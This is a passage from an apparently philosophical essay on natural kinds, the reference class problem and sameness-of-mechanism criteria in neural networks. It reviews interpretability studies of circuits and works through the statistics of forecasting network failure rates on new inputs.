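The rule for splitting and lumping works only if we can say when there are two mechanisms. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that human convention plays some part in this, and that we can't eliminate it. It enters in three places, and each has a counterpart in neural networks:

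| What someone has to decide | In medicine | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Which mechanism defines the kind | Whether to classify an infection by how people catch it or by what it does in the body | Whether to classify networks by how they were trained or by how they compute |
| When two mechanisms are of the same type | Whether two forms of multiple sclerosis are one disease | Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm |
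| Where a mechanism ends | Whether multiple sclerosis begins when immune cells attack myelin or with whatever triggers the attack | Whether the IOI circuit includes the Backup Name Mover Heads |

The first choice matters because causes and disease mechanisms don't always match one to one. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give the example of HIV, which people can catch in several ways but which produces the same symptoms. In late syphilis, one original cause can lead to different disease mechanisms.

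Counting only differences that have effects doesn't settle the second choice. Craver, quoted by Onishi and Serpico, argues that we couldn't detect a difference that had no effect, so this rule would count every difference we can detect. We could ignore small effects, but which effects are small enough to ignore depends on what we want to know.

Slater responds by dropping the requirement that a mechanism hold a kind's properties together. An up quark always has the same spin and charge, and no mechanism seems to keep them together, yet up quarks are a natural kind if anything is. Slater instead requires the cluster of properties to be stable, so that having some of them reliably indicates having the rest.

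This avoids Craver's problem, but Onishi and Serpico argue that it leaves out an important kind of inference. In 2013, biologists described tiny gears that synchronize a young planthopper's hind legs when the insect jumps. They could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the same gears, because such a complicated structure must have a cause that the insects probably share. A stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect that a newly discovered property belongs to it. This objection is especially serious for a network's behavior on untested kinds of input, because that behavior is not yet among the known properties.

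Onishi and Serpico also examine an attempt to replace mechanisms with causal graphs, and find that this approach depends on convention too. Suppose a property needs cause A together with either B or C. We can draw "A with B or C" as one node, or "A with B" and "A with C" as two, and the number of kinds depends on which we choose. They conclude that human interests will always play some part in defining kinds, but that some classifications are still better than others. Once people have chosen a purpose, how well a classification serves it depends on facts about the world.

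De Canson makes a similar point about multiple sclerosis. In one form of the disease, the body partly repairs the damaged myelin and symptoms ease for a while. In another, this repair never happens. Doctors treat these as one disease or two depending on whether the difference matters to what they are doing, and de Canson sees no reason to object. But we can only choose how finely to divide a real grouping. Nobody could make a single disease out of multiple sclerosis and heart disease, because no one mechanism underlies just those two.

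### How much convention a forecast can tolerate

For prediction, we can say more exactly when such a choice is harmless. Suppose M covers two subtypes of case, A and B, with failure rates r_A and r_B, and that B makes up a share w of the cases. The failure rate for M as a whole is

(1 − w) · r_A + w · r_B

If B's share later changes to w′ and the two rates stay the same, the overall rate changes by

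(w′ − w) · (r_B − r_A)

This change is zero if the subtypes fail equally often or if their shares stay the same, so lumping or splitting them gives the same overall forecast. If their failure rates differ by one percentage point, lumping them adds at most one point of error to the overall forecast, however the shares change. Someone who can accept that error can use either classification. If the rates differ by 40 points, the choice matters a lot unless the shares are nearly fixed.

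The acceptable size of a forecasting error depends on the people who rely on the forecast. The network and how people use it determine whether treating two subtypes as one could cause a larger error. This answers Craver's worry about small differences well enough for forecasting, but it doesn't establish which kinds are real.

The formula also needs an estimate of r_B. In Kim's story nobody has examined any nephrite, so there is no estimate, whatever we decide the word "jade" means. M* has the same problem, because all the tests fall on one side of its definition. A researcher can therefore choose freely between coarse and fine classes only when the tests cover every part of the coarse one.

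The choice of which components to include in M can also change which inputs count as cases of M. If M excludes the backup heads, an input on which they take over isn't a case of M, and the tests of M don't support a prediction about it. When both choices are defensible, the researcher can make a prediction under each. The choice doesn't matter if the two predictions agree to within the acceptable error.

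### The reference class problem

Statisticians and insurers face the same choice when they estimate the probability of a single event. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual belongs to many classes, and that the event may have a different frequency in each. To estimate the chance that a particular customer will die within a year, an insurer could use the death rate for people of the same age, with the same illness, or in the same job. Hans Reichenbach later called the class used for such an estimate the reference class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the problem of choosing a reference class also arise for theories that don't define probabilities as frequencies.

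Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have adequate statistics. "People aged 60 with diabetes" is better than "people aged 60", provided the insurer has records of enough such people. The insurer has no statistics for a class that contains only the customer.

This advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only 10 paid for. The attendees included 10 former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he failed to pay seems to be 99% if we go by everyone present, 10% if we go by the scouts and 33% if we go by the Canadians.

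You can tell from the numbers in this version that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. If eleven people had paid, you couldn't tell from the counts whether Alfred was one of them, and the puzzle would work as intended.

For classes that overlap like this, Reichenbach advised collecting data on the cases that belong to both. An insurer may not be able to do that, but researchers studying a network often can. Suppose a network fails on 2% of inputs on which it uses M and on 15% of inputs in French. We can't work out from these figures how often it fails on French inputs on which it uses M, but a researcher can write 200 such inputs and measure the failure rate.

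Whether statistics are adequate depends on the decision they inform. Even an uncertain estimate from a narrow class may be enough to rule out releasing a network.

### Ten failures in 500 tests

Suppose a developer has a network that completes passages about two people by picking the name that occurs only once. The developer tests it on 500 passages and confirms each time that the same attention heads detect the repeated name. The developer uses "M" to refer to these heads and what they do. The network fails on 10 of the 500 passages, so the developer reports that M has a failure rate of 2%.

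All 10 failures are among 25 passages that repeat both names:

| Passages | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name repeated | 475 | 0 | 0% |
| Both names repeated | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| All | 500 | 10 | 2% |

After release, people use the network on long conversations, and half of the passages repeat both names. If the failure rate for each subtype stays the same, the expected overall rate is

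0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 40% = 20%

This is ten times the reported rate, although M is at work as often as before and neither subtype has become harder. The formula for the change gives the same result, since (0.5 − 0.05) × (40% − 0%) = 18 percentage points, which we add to the original 2%. Other shares would give other rates:

| Share of later passages that repeat both names | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|
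| 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% |

The 2% was M's failure rate on one particular mix of passages, but the label "same mechanism" made it sound like a property of M that the developer could carry over to any new use. Testing more passages in the same proportions would not have revealed the mistake. With 5,000 passages, the developer would expect about 100 failures and would report 2% with even more confidence.

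Defining M more narrowly would not by itself have improved the forecast. If M covers only passages that repeat one name, it has no failures in 475 tests, but the developer has no forecast for half of the later passages. Either definition is fine if the developer reports both subtypes and their failure rates, because anyone who knows the new proportions of the subtypes can then calculate the new overall rate.

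The 40% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 tests. A standard 95% interval runs from about 21% to 61%, so the expected overall rate could be from about 11% to 31%, even if the other passages never fail. These statistics are adequate for judging whether the rate is below 5%, but not for telling whether it is 15% or 25%.

Roth and Tolbert describe a general way to choose between two forecasts like these. One forecaster assigns a 2% chance of failure to every passage, and the other assigns 0% or 40% depending on how many names are repeated. Both match the overall failure rate in the tests. We can treat the passages on which they disagree as reference classes and compare each forecast with what happened there. The first forecaster expected half a failure among the 25 passages that repeat both names, but there were ten. Roth and Tolbert argue that two forecasters who disagree substantially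 about many cases can't both stay consistent with the data once we check them this way. This check doesn't give us the true probability for any single passage.

### Justifying the split beforehand

The developer could have known before running any tests that passages repeating both names should be a separate class. M relies on detecting which name is repeated, which is a reason to expect trouble when both are, and anyone can identify these passages without seeing the output.

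Checking whether a passage has an even number of letters is just as easy, but nothing about M suggests that this matters. Splitting the tests that way would only make each class smaller.

If the developer had named the subtype in advance, the results would have been overwhelming evidence that the split was right. If the 10 failures were spread at random among the 500 passages, the chance that all of them would be among those 25 is about 1 in 75 trillion. That calculation does not apply to a class someone draws around the failures afterward. The class "these ten failed passages and those fifteen others" also has a 40% failure rate, but like "grue" it fits the observed cases only because someone chose it to fit.

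If the developer had known about the split in advance, they could also have designed a better test, with 250 passages of each subtype instead of 475 and 25. If the true failure rate for passages repeating both names were 40%, about 100 of the 250 would have failed, and the 95% interval would have run from about 34% to 46%. The raw failure rate over all 500 tests would then have been about 20%, but the developer could still have calculated the rate for any other mix by weighting the two subtypes' rates.

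## Checking a sameness criterion on held-out inputs

A sameness criterion is a rule for deciding whether any two inputs or networks involve the same mechanism. To write one, an analyst must choose how finely to describe the network, which components to count and which cases to group together, and two competent analysts can choose differently. A skeptic could conclude that "same mechanism" means whatever the analyst wants. If so, a developer eager to release a network could always find some criterion under which it uses the same mechanism on new inputs as on the tested ones.

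### Depending on a purpose without being arbitrary

Weather forecasters have to decide how much rain makes a rainy day. A farmer and a wedding planner might want different thresholds, and no fact about the weather makes one of them correct. But once the forecasters agree on one millimeter, they can't choose whether it rains that much on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance.

Sameness criteria similarly depend on people's purposes. If the purpose is to predict whether a network will show behavior B on a stated set of inputs, within a stated tolerance for error, anyone can compare two criteria by counting how often each leads to a wrong prediction. When two parts of a network's activity pass interchange interventions about equally well as the location of some variable, Huang and colleagues likewise suggest preferring the one that better predicts whether the network's answers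 are correct.

Testing on held-out inputs may not identify a single best criterion. If two criteria predict equally well, a forecaster can use either. People still choose the purpose and the tolerance, and they have to state both before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer could widen the tolerance until the favored criterion passed.

The skeptic can reasonably reply that held-out inputs (those nobody used to develop the criterion) also come from some class, so success on them may not carry over to inputs outside that class. This is the reference class problem again. For example, a criterion that works on held-out English passages might fail on French ones.

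Researchers can partly answer this by holding out whole kinds of input, such as a language or a style of picture. The sample size is then the number of kinds. If a criterion works on five randomly chosen kinds, the 95% upper bound on the share of kinds where it fails is about 45%, even if each kind contains thousands of inputs. The answer to the skeptic is therefore strong for inputs like those held out and weakens as inputs differ more from them.

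### Labels first, outputs second

A researcher can test a criterion as follows:

1. State the target behavior, the inputs it covers and the acceptable failure rate.
2. Choose the level of detail and the specification (ablation, metric, threshold and so on), and turn them into a rule that labels an input "same" or "different" from the network's internal activity.
3. Freeze the rule.
4. Label the held-out inputs.
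5. Look at the outputs and count the failures under each label.

The criterion can't be circular because the labels come before the outputs. The test is also stricter than Mahale's rule for filing a statement, which requires only that specifications agree.

Suppose a network fails on 23 of 400 held-out inputs, a rate of 5.75%, and the developer can accept 3%. Here is how two invented criteria might divide those inputs:

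| Criterion | Failures among 300 "same" inputs | Failures among 100 "different" inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 3 (1%) | 20 (20%) |
| Useless | 17 (5.7%) | 6 (6%) |

With the useful criterion, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for "same" inputs is about 2.6%. This is within the tolerance, so the developer could let the network handle those inputs and send the others to a person. Random labels would put about six of the 23 failures in the "different" group, and the chance that they would put 20 or more there is less than one in a billion. The useful criterion has an AUC-ROC of 0.83 and the useless one 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5.

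The size of the "same" group matters as well as its failure rate. A criterion that labels only five inputs "same" could easily have no failures among them, but it would be of little use.

A null result also needs an estimate of what the test could have missed. For the useless criterion, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two failure rates runs from 5 percentage points in one direction to nearly 6 in the other, so the criterion might still have a modest effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives such an estimate for its transfer tests. The tests had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage on a circuit's own frequency band only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

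Freezing the rule matters because an analyst who tries many rules may find a useless one that looks good by chance. A useless criterion that labels 100 of these inputs "different" has about a 3.6% chance of catching ten or more of the 23 failures. Catching ten would mean a failure rate of 10% among those inputs and 4% among the rest, which would look like a real effect. If an analyst tried 50 unrelated useless criteria, the chance that at least one would look this good is about 84%. An analyst choosing among criteria should therefore use one set of inputs to choose and another to test the chosen criterion.

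### A rule that looks only at the inputs

A criterion may pass this test without detecting whether the mechanism is the same. Networks tend to fail on unfamiliar inputs, which also tend to produce unusual internal activity. A rule based only on how closely each input resembles the tested ones, and not on the network's internal activity, might identify the same 20 failures.

The researcher should therefore run such a rule on the same inputs and see what the internal labels add. In this invented result, 300 of the 400 inputs resemble the tested ones and 100 do not:

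| | Resembles tested inputs | Does not resemble them |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" mechanism | 2 failures in 250 (0.8%) | 1 failure in 50 (2%) |
| "Different" mechanism | 9 failures in 50 (18%) | 11 failures in 50 (22%) |

Resemblance alone somewhat predicts failure, since the network fails on 3.7% of the familiar inputs and 12% of the unfamiliar ones. But the internal label also predicts failure within both columns, so it adds information that resemblance does not. If the failure rates within each column had been equal, the developer would not have needed to study the network's internals.

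Huang and colleagues came close to this control by training probes on activity outside the key variable. That activity still carries information about features such as wording. When they changed the currency in the price task, these probes had an AUC-ROC of 0.556, compared with 0.856 for the version of counterfactual simulation that reads the answer from the text. Counterfactual simulation had a smaller advantage where researchers only partly understood the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with distracting text added, it scored 0.810, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence.

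### Early results from GPT-2 small

Two studies from 2024 show that simple criteria based on circuits can err in both directions. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave GPT-2 small IOI passages that repeat the right name, as in "Mary was happy", and searched for a new circuit for each version:

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Heads in circuit | Edges in circuit |
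|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 26 | 110 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 26 | 120 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 26 | 130 |

All three circuits have the same 26 heads, so a criterion that compares heads would label every passage "same", even though the logit difference falls by 65%. With a criterion that compares edges, the result depends on the threshold. The original circuit shares 92% of its edges with the second circuit and 85% with the third, so only the third counts as different at a threshold of 90%, and neither does at 80%. The extra edges all carry information from the extra mentions of the right name, so one could draw the same distinctions by counting names in the prompt.

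The heads' behavior is more informative than their identity. On passages that mention each name twice, the model does better when the right name comes first. Nainani and colleagues traced this partly to one head in an early layer that attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. They also found two S-Inhibition Heads that still focus on the wrong name in these passages, which helps explain why the model usually answers correctly.

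Running the original circuit on its own would have given a misleading forecast of the full model's performance. With everything else ablated, the circuit kept a logit difference of 2.72 on passages with two mentions and 3.17 on those with three, much better than the full model. The ablation had cut the connections through which the repeated "Mary" reaches the heads that detect duplicates, so the circuit detected only the repeated "John". *Certified Circuits* (2026), which presents a way to find circuits with guaranteed stability, reports a similar gap for an image classifier. Its circuits reached 95% accuracy on a standard set of images, compared with 78% for the whole network. Such a circuit must succeed on many images that the network gets wrong, so its results can't show which images the network gets wrong.

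*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports results that show the opposite error, a false alarm. They paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 replacement sentences and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's for all one million pairs. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case. In one of the worst cases, Erica and Justin go to a house and Justin gives a kiss to someone. The model strongly favored "Erica", while the circuit favored "them".

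In all ten of the worst pairs, the full model still ranked the right name first. A criterion that labels the mechanism "different" whenever the circuit diverges from the model would have wrongly predicted errors on these pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active when the sentence mentions a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. If so, it would be fair to call the mechanism different, but that difference would not be a sign of failure.

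The divergence also depended heavily on the replacement sentence. The average divergence fell from 5.15 to 0.59 when the replacement had the same place and object as the original. An input's label could therefore change just because the replacement changed, so the frozen specification should include the replacement.

They also worked out how many random pairs are needed to put a limit on bad cases. Take n independent pairs, sort their divergences from smallest to largest, and pick the one at position k = (p + ε)n, rounded up, where ε is a small safety margin. The chance that this value is at least the true p-th percentile is

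P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

For the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point, 1,049 pairs give 95% confidence, but the worst 1% of pairs can still be arbitrarily bad.

### Circuit stability in addition and logic

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) tested whether a model that uses similar circuits for different versions of a task also performs similarly on them. He sorted addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, he estimated how much ablating each edge of Google's Gemma-2-2B would affect the model's output, then ranked the edges by that effect. He counted two types as equivalent if the correlation between their edge rankings was at least a threshold α.

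The number of groups depends on α. At 0.4 all 64 types form one group, at 0.6 there are about five groups, and near 1 each type forms its own group. Sun mainly used 0.6, near the point where the number of groups starts to grow quickly. At 0.6, problems with a longer first number are in a different group from problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed between these groups, in some cases by more than 20% when the lengths were swapped.

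The circuits differed where performance differed, but a rule that only counted digits could have produced the same five groups, since they closely follow digit counts. The circuits' contribution was to give a reason to compare the two orders, because a person who understands addition would expect the order not to matter.

Within a group, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, and a curve fitted to the decline had an R² above 0.99. This fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the curve has three adjustable parameters and the group with operands of equal length has only eight types. A better test would be to fit the curve to short numbers and then predict accuracy on longer ones.

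Sun's second experiment tested Microsoft's phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" never changes its value. The model still used different circuits for expressions with and without parentheses, and adding parentheses lowered its performance by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the value. The model again used different circuits, but its performance stayed about the same.

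Sun reasonably concludes that a model should use different circuits when the task calls for it. But a finding that the circuits differ then predicts success when the task calls for different circuits and failure when it doesn't. An analyst could choose whichever prediction fits the results, unless the criterion specifies beforehand which one applies. One could fix a rule in advance, such as "expect failures if the circuits differ on inputs whose right answers should not differ", and Sun's results would be a good reason to test it on new tasks.

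### Two tests from 2026

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) come closest to following the full procedure in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They studied 13 language models on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits ("44 + 22") or in words. For each model, they found the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to its answers on the digit problems and kept this circuit fixed. They then calculated each worded problem's loading, the total contribution of those units to the model's answer.

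| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Median correlation of loading with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.29 |

The calculation needs no labeled data because it doesn't use the correct answer. It does use the model's own answer, so, like counterfactual simulation, it can't predict an answer, only check one the model has already given.

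The model almost always failed on problems with a low loading, but its results on problems with a high loading were still uncertain. A low loading would therefore be a good reason to distrust an answer. However, the argument from tested to untested behavior needs a "same" label that reliably goes with success, and a high loading would be only weak support for an answer.

de Varda and colleagues compared loading with simpler predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest was entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. In Spanish, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. Loading still added information in all three languages. But the comparison included no measure of the problem itself, although the problems varied in their number of digits and terms and in whether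 they required carrying. If longer problems have both lower loadings and more errors, counting digits might predict some of the same failures.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked whole networks instead of single inputs. They used pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained 48 image classifiers on three styles and tested them on the fourth. To predict the ranking, they found a circuit for each object in each training style and computed

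score = average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects

where each comparison is between two styles. If a classifier's dog circuits for photographs and cartoons are very alike, and its dog and horse circuits are not, its score is high.

The rank correlation between this score and accuracy on the unseen style was 0.88. The corresponding correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles and 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between activations. Resemblance between inputs can't explain the result, because all the classifiers were tested on the same pictures, so any measure of the pictures alone would give them all the same score. The training method doesn't fully explain it either. Some methods produced both higher scores and better accuracy, but the correlation was at least 0.89 among classifiers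 trained with the same method.

This is the best evidence so far that preserved circuits are associated with good generalization, but it concerns which of several networks to choose. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that any individual prediction is correct. They also prove that their ranking becomes more reliable as the number of styles grows, provided that the styles are drawn independently and at random from some population and that classifiers that are more accurate across that population have higher scores. They checked the second condition on three picture collections, with four to six styles each, but did not prove it in general. The skeptic's objection applies to the first condition. Even if people had drawn the four styles at random and the score had worked perfectly on all of them, it could still fail on about half of all the styles that people might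 use.
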